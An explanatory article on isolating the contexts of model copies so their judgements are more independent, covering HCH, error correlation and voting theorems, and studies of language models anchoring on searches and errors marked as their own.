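# Context isolation and independent judgement among copies of one reasoner

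## Teams of copies and what a separate context is

Context isolation is a way of organising a team whose members are all copies of one reasoner. The copies have the same knowledge, abilities and dispositions, and the organiser controls which instructions, documents and writing by other copies each one sees. Engineers who build software on large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) do this routinely, because they can start ten runs of one model as easily as one. Some years earlier, researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, discussed similar teams made up of copies of an imagined person. People who keep copies apart today often hope this will make the copies' judgements more independent, and so more useful as checks on one another.

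Suppose an analyst spends three weeks writing a report on whether a town should replace its water mains. In the first week she settles on a figure for leakage, and she builds four chapters on it. On the last day, a perfect copy of her, made before the work began, reads the finished text. The copy knows only what the analyst knew at the start, so if the analyst never learned that old iron pipes fail in a certain way, neither did the copy. But the copy did not choose the leakage figure and has never defended it in a meeting, so she may stop at chapter two and wonder where it came from.

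### What groups of people gain from being groups

Groups of people tend to do better than individuals for several reasons, and only some of them apply to a team of copies. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, an overview of research on group performance, describes most of these reasons.

An obvious advantage of a team is that its members have different expertise. A hospital can treat more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors could, and people who know how to do something can teach the others. A team of copies loses both benefits, since no copy starts out knowing anything the others don't. Copies still add working hours, so ten copies of one therapist could see as many patients as ten different therapists.

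Averaging the answers of several copies can reduce random errors, but not an error that every copy makes. When many people guess the weight of an object, their random errors tend to cancel, so the average is usually closer to the truth than a single guess. One person's guesses also vary between attempts. *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin*, from the Psychonomic Society, notes that the average of several estimates by one person can be more accurate than that person's best single estimate. Some of the apparent benefit of asking two people can therefore come from asking one person twice.

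Discussion can make a group's estimates more accurate, but it is less clear that copies would benefit. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked more than 4,000 people at an event to estimate eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and then had groups of five discuss half of them and agree on answers. WPSU (2018), a public radio station in Pennsylvania, reported that averages from these groups were more accurate than averages from the same number of people working alone. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt looked for the cause of such gains in two experiments on estimation. Members' own estimates became much more accurate as they interacted, and once the researchers controlled for that improvement, the group's judgement was no better than the average of its members' judgements. Whether copies could improve in the same way depends on what they get from talking. Someone who knows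 the height of a ten-storey building can tell the others, but copies have no such facts to share unless they have read different things. If talking makes people spell out a method they would otherwise have skipped, copies might gain as well.

The analyst's copy can still offer a fresh look. AI Impacts describes a 1932 study in which Shaw compared individuals with groups of four on reasoning problems. Nobody solved the last two problems, but the suggestions that groups rejected along the way were mostly wrong, and someone other than the proposer had rejected them. That person had a different mind from the proposer's and also hadn't made the suggestion. It is hard to tell from a study of ordinary groups which difference mattered. Researchers can separate the two with a team of copies, because a copy has the same mind as the proposer and, if it joins late enough, no stake in the suggestion.

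### Iterated amplification and HCH

Alignment researchers turned to teams of copies because two ways of training an AI system, showing it good answers and grading its answers, run into trouble when a task is too hard for people to do or judge. In iterated amplification, proposed by Paul Christiano, a person gives parts of a hard question to several copies of an AI assistant and combines their replies. The combined answer should be better than the person or the assistant could manage alone, so the assistant then learns to produce such answers directly. The improved assistant replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats.

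HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised version of the same arrangement, without the training. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018; first published in 2016), Christiano imagined a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano thought HCH was the best way then available to specify precisely a person's "enlightened judgment", but said it had plenty of problems.

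Richard Kennaway asked how the chain of consultations ever stops, and what the copies add if they merely relay an answer that Hugh could have given himself. A commenter called Vaniver replied with a strategy that works, in which Hugh answers the questions he can and splits up the ones he cannot. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that he could prove it from three smaller results, and ask for each separately. Each copy does the same until the questions are easy enough to answer outright, and then the copies pass the proofs back up. Copies on different branches do not talk to each other, so they might prove the same small result thousands of times.

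Kennaway was not persuaded. He wrote that at best this gives the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, only faster. But the speedup can be very large. Another commenter, cousin_it, proposed a tree ten levels deep in which each copy has one day and may ask ten questions. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion copies and about three million years of thought, although no copy thinks for longer than a day. Christiano guessed that it could get from no calculus to general relativity, but conceded that most people were less optimistic. In reply, cousin_it said that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

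Ought, an organisation that set out to study such teams, gives a smaller version on its *Factored Cognition* project page. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question and may hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies, who each have 15 minutes of their own. 100 copies add 25 hours of work, and if each copy has 100 helpers too, the next layer adds another 2,500 hours. Ought uses the term "factored cognition" for mechanisms like this, which break thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks.

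How much a copy knows about the rest of the job depends on the design. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes one method, iteration, in which each copy receives the problem and the previous copy's partial answer, and can leave notes for the next copy. In another method, recursion, each copy receives only a smaller question whose answer helps with the original one. A copy that has to find 351 × 5019 might ask for 300 × 5019, and a separate copy does that multiplication without seeing the larger one. The purpose of this separation was to record deliberation as explicit actions in narrow contexts, so that a machine-learning system could learn to imitate each small step. Ought did not separate the copies to get independent judgements.

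Commenters on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, debated whether enough copies of a non-expert could make up for missing expertise. John Wentworth gave the example of a business owner who needs a contract. He expected an owner who is also an expert in contract law to end up with a much better contract than a lawyer and an untrained owner could write together. One participant suggested that the untrained owner might catch up if given a year to study the law, and that a team of 2^100 copies of the owner might do as well. A sceptic objected that many people thinking briefly are not equivalent to one person thinking for a long time. Defenders answered with the example of choosing a house. Each clone could check one feature of one neighbourhood, while other clones compared the findings and passed a verdict upwards. The defenders agreed that this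 assumes problems can be divided into such pieces, which is itself disputed. One defender then restated what the proposal needs, which is that a large team of copies of a non-expert should be able to match an expert.

### Contexts, runs and subagents

Language models made such copies ordinary. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which normally stay fixed once training ends. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines the context as the tokens a model works from when it produces output. These include its instructions, descriptions of the tools it can use, documents, and the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier messages. Because the weights don't change during a run, everything the run has learned about its task is in its context. An engineer can therefore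 create the equivalent of the analyst's copy, with the same abilities and no memory of the drafting, just by starting a new run with a fresh context.

Two runs can differ even when their contexts are identical. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. Answers still vary at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced this variation to the load on the server. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result, and the order can depend on how many requests the server is processing together.

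The laboratory gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd token, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the laboratory switched to software that always added numbers in the same order, all 1,000 texts were the same.

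Such accidents can grow because each new token becomes part of the context for the next. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that rounding differences early in a run can lead a reasoning model to a different chain of thought and affect its accuracy. Variation between runs of the same copy on the same input is sampling noise, which is a weak form of disagreement. For example, the eight runs that wrote "New York City" did not reflect a different view of where Feynman was born.

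An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, such as tools for reading files and editing code. A subagent is a separate run that the agent starts for one part of the job. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a subagent normally begins without the parent's conversation. The parent writes it a prompt and receives only its final message. A variant called a fork starts with a copy of the whole conversation. Subagents can also start subagents, so one request can grow into a tree much like Hugh's. A fresh context still contains the parent's prompt, which can pass an early conclusion on to the subagent.

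People who work together are partly isolated by default, because they can't hand over their memories and must rely on summaries. *Context as a Resource* (2026) describes an agent system that relies on the ability of model runs with the same weights to pick up the same context and carry on, with no written handover. Isolating such copies is therefore a deliberate choice that needs a reason.

One reason to split a job among copies is that models recall information less accurately as the context fills up, a decline known as context rot. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) worked out when this makes a team worthwhile. Earlier proofs had shown that, without new information, a single ideal reasoner with everything in view does at least as well as any team. Real models fall short of that ideal, so splitting a long job helps once the errors avoided by fresh contexts outweigh the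 information lost in summaries between copies. On a ledger-reconciliation task, Anchan and Sen calculated that a relay of fresh copies, each handling five steps, would overtake a single run at about ten steps. The relay did better at all three lengths they tried, which were 20, 50 and 100 steps. However, their measurements combine the effect of a long context being harder to use with the effect of earlier mistakes making further ones more likely.

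The other reason to use a separate context is to leave out the history of the first run. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a subagent for reviewing finished code because it "doesn't inherit the assumptions, context, or blind spots" of the main conversation. The reviewer's context doesn't include the approaches rejected or the trade-offs weighed in the first run. For small tasks or closely dependent steps, the same guide recommends staying in one conversation, since every subagent uses tokens and adds a layer between the developer and the work.

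### A weak claim and a strong one

A run may miss a bug because its context is full of its own reasons for writing the code that way, or because nothing in its training equipped it to notice bugs of that kind. A fresh context can help with the first kind of blind spot but not the second, because every copy has the same weights.

The claim for isolation has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that isolation stops copies from repeating one another's commitments or their own earlier ones. For example, the analyst's copy does not defend the leakage figure, because she never chose it. The strong form is that isolation makes the copies' views as independent as those of different people, so that three isolated copies would be worth as much as three analysts with separate careers. The weak form can be true even if the strong form is false, so they need different tests. A researcher can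 test the weak form by comparing copies that have seen the earlier work with copies that have not. Testing the strong form requires a comparison with other people or other models.

An organiser can isolate copies in four main ways. The first is to hide the history of the work, for example by giving the analyst's copy the finished report but none of the drafts. The second is to run separate attempts, with several copies each writing the whole report without seeing the others' pages. The third is to split the question, so that one copy works on how pipes fail and another on what new ones cost. The fourth is to split the information, so that one copy reads the repair logs and another reads the engineers' survey before both say whether the town should replace its mains.

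## What independence can mean for identical reasoners

A copy's answer depends on the reasoner, the copy's context and sampling noise. Copies share the reasoner, so when two of them disagree, the cause must be a difference in context or noise. An organiser who wants independent judgements from copies can therefore vary only the context and the sampling.

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, sorts the influences on a group's votes into common causes, which can affect several voters, and private causes, which affect only one. In a courtroom, the temperature is a common cause and one judge's bad night is a private cause. For copies, the weights are always a common cause and sampling noise is normally private. Context can be either, depending on how many copies see it. Sunstein, in *Group Judgments*, gives the example of people guessing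 how many beans are in a jar that holds 800. If the experimenter mentions to everyone that many jars hold 500, everyone's guess, and therefore the average, is likely to be too low. If only one person hears the remark, it distorts only that person's guess.

Votes can be statistically dependent even when no vote influences another, because they can have common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls it a tempting mistake to think otherwise. People who vote in secret, for example, may have read the same misleading report. Copies of one reasoner in separate contexts have a common cause in their shared weights, even if they have read nothing in common.

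### Three parts of an error

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, split the error in a numerical estimate into three parts:

error = overall bias + error specific to the question + noise of one run

The overall bias is the reasoner's average error over all questions. The question-specific error is the difference between its average error on this question and the overall bias. The noise is the remaining error in a single run, and it averages to zero over many runs on the same question.

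Suppose three copies of the analyst estimate how many kilometres of water main the town should replace, and the right answer is 100. The analyst tends to overestimate lengths by 5 kilometres. On this question she overestimates by another 15, because she never learned the way old iron pipes fail. Noise adds −6, +1 and +2 to the three answers, which come out as 114, 121 and 122. Their mean is 119 and their median is 121. With more copies, both would settle near 120, which is 20 kilometres too high.

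If every answer is 20 kilometres too high, the mean and median are too. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that the same is true of any rule whose result rises by x when every answer rises by x. To remove the shared error, the organiser must either use something besides the answers, such as a correction learned from questions with known answers, or change the copies or what they read.

Context isolation changes what the copies read. If all three have seen a draft with an inflated figure, the draft's effect is part of their shared error. If only one has seen it, the effect is closer to noise, and the other two answers can dilute it. But the 15-kilometre error from not knowing about iron pipes stays in every answer unless some copy's context supplies the missing fact.

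### How many answers a team is worth

Let A be the variance of the question-specific error from one question to another, and B the variance of the noise. The intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), is the share of the total variance that copies have in common:

ρ = A / (A + B)

Averaging N copies leaves a variance of A + B/N, because only the noise shrinks. If the answers had nothing in common, the average of M of them would have a variance of (A + B)/M. The effective number is the M that makes the two variances equal:

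effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The effective number for 30 copies is about 4.4 when ρ is 0.2 and about 1.1 when ρ is 0.9. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at 0.2 even a million copies are equivalent to fewer than five independent answers. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's main experiment, where small language models made rough numerical estimates, the median ρ was about 0.9. The formula leaves out the overall bias, which is the same for any number of copies.

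A higher effective number doesn't always mean a better team. If a reasoner has A = 9 and B = 1, ρ is 0.9 and the average of 30 copies has a variance of about 9.03. If each copy becomes more erratic, so that B rises to 36, ρ falls to 0.2 and the effective number rises from 1.1 to 4.4, but the variance of the average also rises, to 10.2. The team looks more diverse only because its members have become worse. For this reason, Fortuna and Bertalanič count a change as reducing shared error only if A falls and the team's answers improve. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, likewise defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors and distinguishes it from spread among the estimates.

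### Independent on one question, correlated across many

Copies can be independent in two senses. Their runs can be independent given the question, meaning that once the question and context are fixed, one run's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Separate sampling normally ensures this, just as separate tosses of one bent coin are independent. The copies' errors can also be uncorrelated across questions, meaning that the copies don't tend to fail on the same ones, but separate sampling does nothing to ensure this. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) explains that answers that are independent on each question become dependent over a set of mixed difficulty, because all the models do well on the easy questions and badly on the hard ones.

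Copies that don't influence one another can still make statistically dependent errors, because one copy's failure gives an observer information about the question. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, describe an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty". The observer will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too, although no juror has influenced another.

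The difference matters most when copies vote. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) concerns a majority vote between two options, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently, then a larger group is more likely to be right, and that likelihood approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, three voters who are each right 67% of the time have a majority that is right about 74% of the time.

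Suppose copies of one reasoner answer ten yes-or-no questions. Each copy is right 90% of the time on six of them and 20% of the time on the other four, so its average accuracy is 62%. As the team grows, the majority becomes nearly certain to be right on the six questions and wrong on the four, so its accuracy approaches 60%. Someone who put the 62% average into the theorem would wrongly expect a large team to be almost always right.

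| Number of votes | Accuracy the theorem gives for 62% | Actual accuracy of the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| 3 | 67.7% | 62.5% |
| 11 | 79.6% | 60.4% |
| 101 | 99.3% | 60.0% |

The copies' accuracy rises slightly at three votes and then falls. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* when they took votes among answers from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to high-school physics questions. More votes improved accuracy on the easy questions but reduced it on the hard ones.

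Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, proves that the accuracy of a very large vote is the share of questions on which a single run is right more than half the time, plus half the share on which it is right exactly half the time. Liu also shows how to use two runs per question to predict whether voting is worthwhile. If a single run is right more than half the time overall, three votes are guaranteed to beat one when exactly one of the two runs is right more than twice as often as both are wrong. In the example, exactly one run is right 23.6% of the time and both are wrong 26.2% of the time, so a gain is not guaranteed, and the actual gain is half a percentage point. Liu's formula for the correlation between runs in whether they are right gives a ρ of about 0.5 here.

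Dietrich traces the misuse of the theorem to a switch between two kinds of probability. People argue that voters are competent by considering a varied set of problems, on most of which the voters do well, but argue that they are independent by holding one problem fixed, with all its evidence and circumstances. Dietrich writes that "one cannot have it both ways". In the example, the copies are independent on each of the four hard questions but right only 20% of the time. Over all ten questions, they are right 62% of the time but aren't independent.

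A vote can still approach certainty when voters' errors are correlated. Sunstein reports that the theorem has proved robust when voters with similar training tend to be right or wrong together. According to *Odds Law* (2026), a majority vote still approaches the truth as the group grows, though more slowly, as long as shared causes never push the voters' accuracy below one half. If the 20% in the example were 55%, a large enough team would get all ten questions right. The loss is permanent only on questions that copies get wrong more often than right. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) adds that correlated errors can change how many votes an organiser should require when wrongly approving something and wrongly rejecting it are not equally harmful.

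Dietrich and List prove that when all jurors see the same evidence, the majority's chance of being right approaches, as the jury grows, the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, adding jurors won't help. Their result assumes that each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would. Copies that share a blind spot as well as the evidence may not meet this assumption, and then a large team does worse than the evidence allows.

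Engineers sometimes cite the theorem for teams that don't meet its conditions. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) had one model classify speakers at city council meetings in three ways, with different examples or surrounding material in the context each time. The three versions were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. The paper acknowledges that the versions share a model and calls the result consistent with the theorem "under weak positive correlation". But three fully independent classifiers with those accuracies would have reached about 94%, a gain of more than seven percentage points over the best single version instead of one.

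### Why hiding evidence should never help

A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 implies that hiding part of the context from a copy should be pointless at best. Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who wanted a reason for the principle of total evidence, which tells people to use all the evidence they have. Ayer's example was a bet on a horse called Eclipse. A bettor could estimate the probability that Eclipse will win from the jockey alone or from everything they know. Ayer asked why the second probability is preferable if each is correct relative to its own evidence.

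*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out Good's proof that a reasoner never expects to do worse by making a free observation before choosing. The proof assumes that the reasoner updates beliefs by the rules of probability and then chooses the option with the highest expected value. The paper also sets out earlier versions of the proof by Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage.

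Suppose the analyst's copy must approve the leakage figure or send it back. She scores 1 for approving a sound figure, −1 for approving an unsound one and 0 for sending it back. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the figure is sound, so approving it has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. She therefore sends it back, since 0 is the higher score.

Now suppose she can read the analyst's notes first, without penalty. She thinks they are equally likely to describe a measurement or a guess. The figure is 70% likely to be sound if it was measured and 10% likely if it was guessed. She would approve a measured figure, for an expected score of 0.4, and send back a guessed one, for a score of 0. Her expected score before opening the notes is therefore 0.2, compared with 0 without them.

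In the general proof, a reasoner who looks before choosing can pick the best option for each thing she might see, so her expected score is an average of maxima. If she doesn't look, she has to pick one option for all cases, so her expected score is the maximum of the averages. The average of the maxima is always at least as large, and the two are equal if nothing she could see would change her choice.

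Good counted consulting one's own records as a kind of observation, so the theorem covers the history of a piece of work. If reading took no time or effort, an ideal reviewer would read every draft and every rejected approach and give each its proper weight. She might still be unlucky, because a tip can mislead, as Ahmed and Salow note in *Don't Look Now*. The theorem is only about what the reasoner should expect beforehand.

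Philosophers have found exceptions. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* mentions a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and can first find out who the villain is. Knowing would spoil the novel, so the reader does better not to look. Ahmed and Salow imagine a glance at an unmarked clock whose hand can point in any of 60 directions. The glance narrows the direction down to three neighbouring numbers, with the true one in the middle. The outer two are even if the true number is odd, and odd if it is even, so the glance always favours the wrong answer to "odd or even?". The case depends on the disputed assumption that people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what it is. Few reviews of finished work resemble either case.

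### Four ways isolation can still pay

The theorem is about one ideal reasoner making one choice with free evidence. Teams of real copies differ from this, and isolation can help them for four reasons. A copy may weigh the history badly, separate searches may explore more possibilities, a long context may degrade a copy's attention, and a team that combines answers may need each copy to answer separately.

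The analyst's notes are worth reading only if the copy weighs them properly. If reading them leads her to approve the figure whether they describe a measurement or a guess, her expected score is −0.2, and she would do better without them. Ahmed and Salow cite work by Geanakoplos on how such failures arise. People take a signal at face value, forget things, think wishfully, cling to what they already believe or fail to imagine alternatives. Whoever hides the history from a copy is assuming that the harm from misusing it would outweigh its value.

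In a search, the best choice for each copy can be bad for the team. Suppose one method solves 60% of problems, another independently solves 30%, and someone can recognise a correct solution. A copy maximising its own chance of success will choose the better method. If ten copies all do so, and the method works for all of them or for none, the team solves 60%. If one of the ten tried the other method, the team would solve 72%. Copies that have all read a draft based on the better method may be especially likely to stick to it. Isolation removes the draft's influence, but the copies may still all choose the same method. An organiser who knows both methods can assign them to different copies.

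Context rot violates the theorem's condition that evidence be free, because reading even a useful page of the history can make the copy less accurate on the other pages.

### When copies see earlier votes

Separate answers can matter even if every copy reasons perfectly from what it sees. Suppose eleven copies vote on a yes-or-no question that each would get right 70% of the time on its own. If they vote separately, the majority is right 92% of the time.

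If the copies vote in turn, and each sees the earlier votes but not the reasons for them, the first copy votes for the answer it has worked out. The second does the same, even if it disagrees with the first, because the first copy's answer is no more reliable than its own. If the first two votes agree, the third copy votes with them whatever it has worked out, because two answers outweigh one when all are equally reliable. The fourth copy knows that the third would have voted that way regardless, so it is in the same position and also votes with the first two, as does every later copy.

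This is an information cascade. Once it starts, further votes add no information beyond the first two agreeing votes. If the first two votes differ, they cancel out and the process starts again with the third copy. The majority of eleven copies is now right only about 84% of the time.

No copy has made a mistake in its reasoning. The third copy raises its own chance of being right from 70% to 78% by taking the earlier votes into account, in line with Good's theorem. But the organiser can no longer tell from its vote what it had worked out for itself, and the majority vote depended on that information. The organiser can avoid this loss by collecting all eleven votes before showing any of them to the copies. Sunstein similarly recommends that people in groups state their views anonymously before discussion.

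On a question that each copy gets right only 30% of the time, voting separately is instead worse than voting in turn. Eleven separate votes give the right answer about 8% of the time, and eleven votes in turn about 16%, because two lucky votes sometimes start a cascade. Separate voting therefore makes the team more likely to be right on some questions and less likely on others, and the organiser usually can't tell which kind they have. Dietrich argues that finding out whether voters are competent on a particular problem may be even harder than solving it.

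## How a model's own earlier text biases its later judgement

One reason to hide the history of a piece of work from a copy is that the copy may anchor on it, giving an early answer, plan or figure more weight than the evidence justifies. A fresh context is meant to prevent this. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, language models anchored on text marked as their own. They followed up searches that had plainly failed, and they didn't correct errors that they would have corrected in a user's message.

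Chat software marks each message in the context as coming from the user, a tool or the model. The model relies on these marks to tell who wrote what, because it doesn't remember writing anything. Researchers can therefore make any sentence appear to be the model's own by putting it in the model's turn.

Suppose a model has written a report on a town's water mains and must now decide whether the report's leakage figure is sound. It might judge the figure too leniently because the context marks it as the model's own. It might be swayed by reading the figure and four chapters of argument, whoever wrote them. Or the context might be so long that the model checks less carefully, whatever the text is about. A fresh copy that receives only the finished report doesn't see the text marked as its own, or the notes and drafts that made the context long. But it still reads the figure and the argument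 for it, so if those cause the bias, the fresh context won't help much.

### Judging one's own search

In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how the authorship mark affects agents that search the web. These agents write a query, read short summaries of the results, and then either open a page or search again with different words. The researchers suspected that agents open useless pages because the pages came from their own queries. They called this tendency inertia bias and their test IBIS, for Inertia Bias in Information Seeking.

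To build the test, the researchers had a language model write 1,016 factual questions with search queries, and kept the 712 that three other models rated highly. They ran each query on Google. Three people then judged from the summaries whether the right next step was to search again, open a page or answer at once. The researchers discarded the cases on which the three disagreed and those that called for an immediate answer. This left 245 cases in which the results were irrelevant and the agent should search again, and 209 in which it should open a page.

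Each model saw every case in two forms. In "agentic mode", the model's own turn contained a call to the search tool, and the results followed. In "observer mode", the same results appeared in the user's message, with no sign that the model had searched for them. Both forms included the same reminder to search again if the summaries looked unhelpful.

| Model | Searched again when right: own search | Searched again when right: outside material | Opened a page when right: own search | Opened a page when right: outside material |
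|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68% | 82% | 95% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 62% | 98% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 59% | 98% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 25% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen3-Max | 26% | 41% | 98% | 97% |

All six models were worse at abandoning a failed search when it appeared to be their own (agentic mode). Zhang and colleagues describe the gap as roughly 15 to 30 percentage points for almost all models, though it was 39 points for GPT-4.1. When a model got a case right in only one of the two modes, the mistake was in agentic mode 92% of the time.

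The researchers also tested whether 18 surface features of the search results could predict which cases flipped between right and wrong. The features included the number of results, the length of the summaries and the overlap in wording between query and summary. Predictions based on them were no better than guessing, both for whether a case would flip and for the direction. Subtler features, such as how tempting a wrong result looks, might still explain the flips.

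The last two columns of the table show the bias helping. Models that appeared to have done the search were more willing to open pages in general, which is right when the results are good. In observer mode, GPT-4.1 gained 39 points on failed searches but lost 12 on successful ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, it does better as an observer only when about a quarter or more of its searches fail. That rate is realistic. In a manual count of GPT-4.1's work on a set of research questions, the team found that 24% of searches had misdirected the agent because it didn't recognise irrelevant results.

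Qwen3-Max generated the queries when the researchers built the test. The researchers then inserted the search into the turn of the model being tested, so no model wrote a query in the conversation where it judged the results. IBIS therefore measures the effect of presenting a search as the model's own. It doesn't measure any further attachment that might come from having reasoned towards the query.

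### A search agent that isolates two decisions

Zhang and colleagues used the finding to design NIS-Agent, a search agent in which a manager plans the research and a worker does the searching. After each search, a filter receives the task, the query and the results, but not the rest of the worker's history, and selects the pages worth opening. If none are, it rewrites the query.

The other isolated decision comes when the manager reaches a candidate answer. A validation module rewrites the manager's reasoning as a chain of steps, each citing the steps it depends on. It then checks each step using only that step's premises. The manager receives the module's suggestions and can reject them, because it still has the full context.

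With the filter, GPT-4.1 recognised 87% of the failed searches in IBIS and still opened a page in 96% of the cases where it should have. The filter helped some other models less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised fewer failed searches with the filter than in observer mode, though more than in agentic mode.

The researchers also compared the isolated filter with one that ran inside the worker's context. On 50 research questions, the in-context filter reduced the average number of searches from 9.6 to 8.9, and the isolated one reduced it from 9.4 to 7.6. This is fairly direct evidence that isolation itself helps, because if the agent had only needed a reminder to filter, the in-context filter would have helped as much.

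The results for the whole system are harder to interpret. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for AI assistants, NIS-Agent with GPT-4o answered 61.8% of 165 questions correctly. The baseline, an open-source agent, answered 54.9% correctly and used about 50% more tokens. Removing the filter from NIS-Agent lowered its score to 59.4%. Removing the step-by-step check but keeping the rewritten chain lowered it to 58.8%, and removing validation altogether lowered it to 57.0%. These drops are only four, five and eight questions, so some of them could be due to chance.

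The validation module made a much larger difference on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. GPT-4.1 solved 35.3% of the 2025 problems when it checked its work with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 68.7% with the module. On the 2024 problems, its score rose from 49.3% to 74.7%. GPT-4o improved from 7.3% to 26.7% on the 2025 problems and from 13.7% to 29.4% on the 2024 problems. The module also breaks the solution into steps and suggests repairs, so isolation was not the only change. The experiment doesn't show how much a step-by-step check would have achieved with the full history in view.

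Isolation sometimes caused failures. One question asked for a figure deep in a company's annual report, but the search summary gave only the report's title and date, so the filter judged the page irrelevant and skipped it. Zhang and colleagues found that such failures were rare, and the agent could often recover by finding the same evidence on another page. They found no recurring pattern of harm from the validation module, and they attribute this to the manager's power to overrule it.

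### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) applied the idea behind IBIS, which is about decisions, to plain errors. The experiment put a wrong answer or faulty reasoning either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and recorded whether the model still reached the right answer. It used 286 trivial questions (with errors such as 1 + 1 = 3), 1,313 school mathematics problems with a mistake inserted by a language model, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that models had actually made.

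Tsui defines the blind spot as the share of a model's corrections that disappears when the error moves into its own turn:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

On the school problems, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97% of the time when the error was the user's and 66% when it was the model's own, a blind spot of 33%. The average blind spot across 14 openly available models was 64.5%. None of the 14 was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering.

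Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. On the school problems, the 14 models' average accuracy when the error was their own rose from 18% to 80% with "Wait", close to the 88% they reached when the error was the user's. Lack of knowledge therefore doesn't explain most of their failures to fix their own errors.

Tsui attributes this to training data. Polished answers give a model few examples of people stopping halfway to correct themselves. In the datasets that developers commonly use to turn a raw model into an assistant, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a change of course. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

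This experiment changes the error's position along with its author. An assistant would normally reply to an error in the user's message, but an error in its own turn comes at a point where it would often just stop. Tsui acknowledges that this design can't separate the two and limits the claim to "conversational role" rather than authorship. That role has a measurable effect inside the model. Tsui calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two conditions and subtracted it while Llama-3.1-8B was processing its own error. The model's accuracy on the school problems rose from 2% to as much as 31%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the model's activity in this direction, so it probably works in some other way.

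The 64.5% figure doesn't measure how many real mistakes a fresh copy would catch. When Tsui showed each of three small models its own errors in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have missed some of the rest because they lacked the relevant knowledge, which a fresh copy would lack too. *Cross-Context Review*, a 2026 paper on checking work in a new session, suggests that such a review helps by removing the trigger for the blind spot, but its experiments don't measure this.

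### A mathematical account with gaps

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a theory of why models overlook their own errors. A model's internal state can be represented as a list of numbers that changes at each step as the model writes. A matrix can describe how a small change at one step affects the next, and the product of these matrices gives the effect of an early error on the final state. If the product's largest eigenvalue is below 1 in magnitude, errors tend to fade as the model writes, and if it is above 1, some of them grow.

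Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a blind spot exists if and only if r is at least 1. For Llama-3-8B, they estimate r at 1.31 and report a blind spot of 64%. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, they estimate r at 0.74 and report a blind spot of 7%.

The argument doesn't explain Tsui's result. According to the argument, an error from outside is fixed text in the prompt, while the model's own error is a disturbance that travels through its internal state. But in Tsui's experiment the researcher wrote both errors into the context, so both were fixed text.

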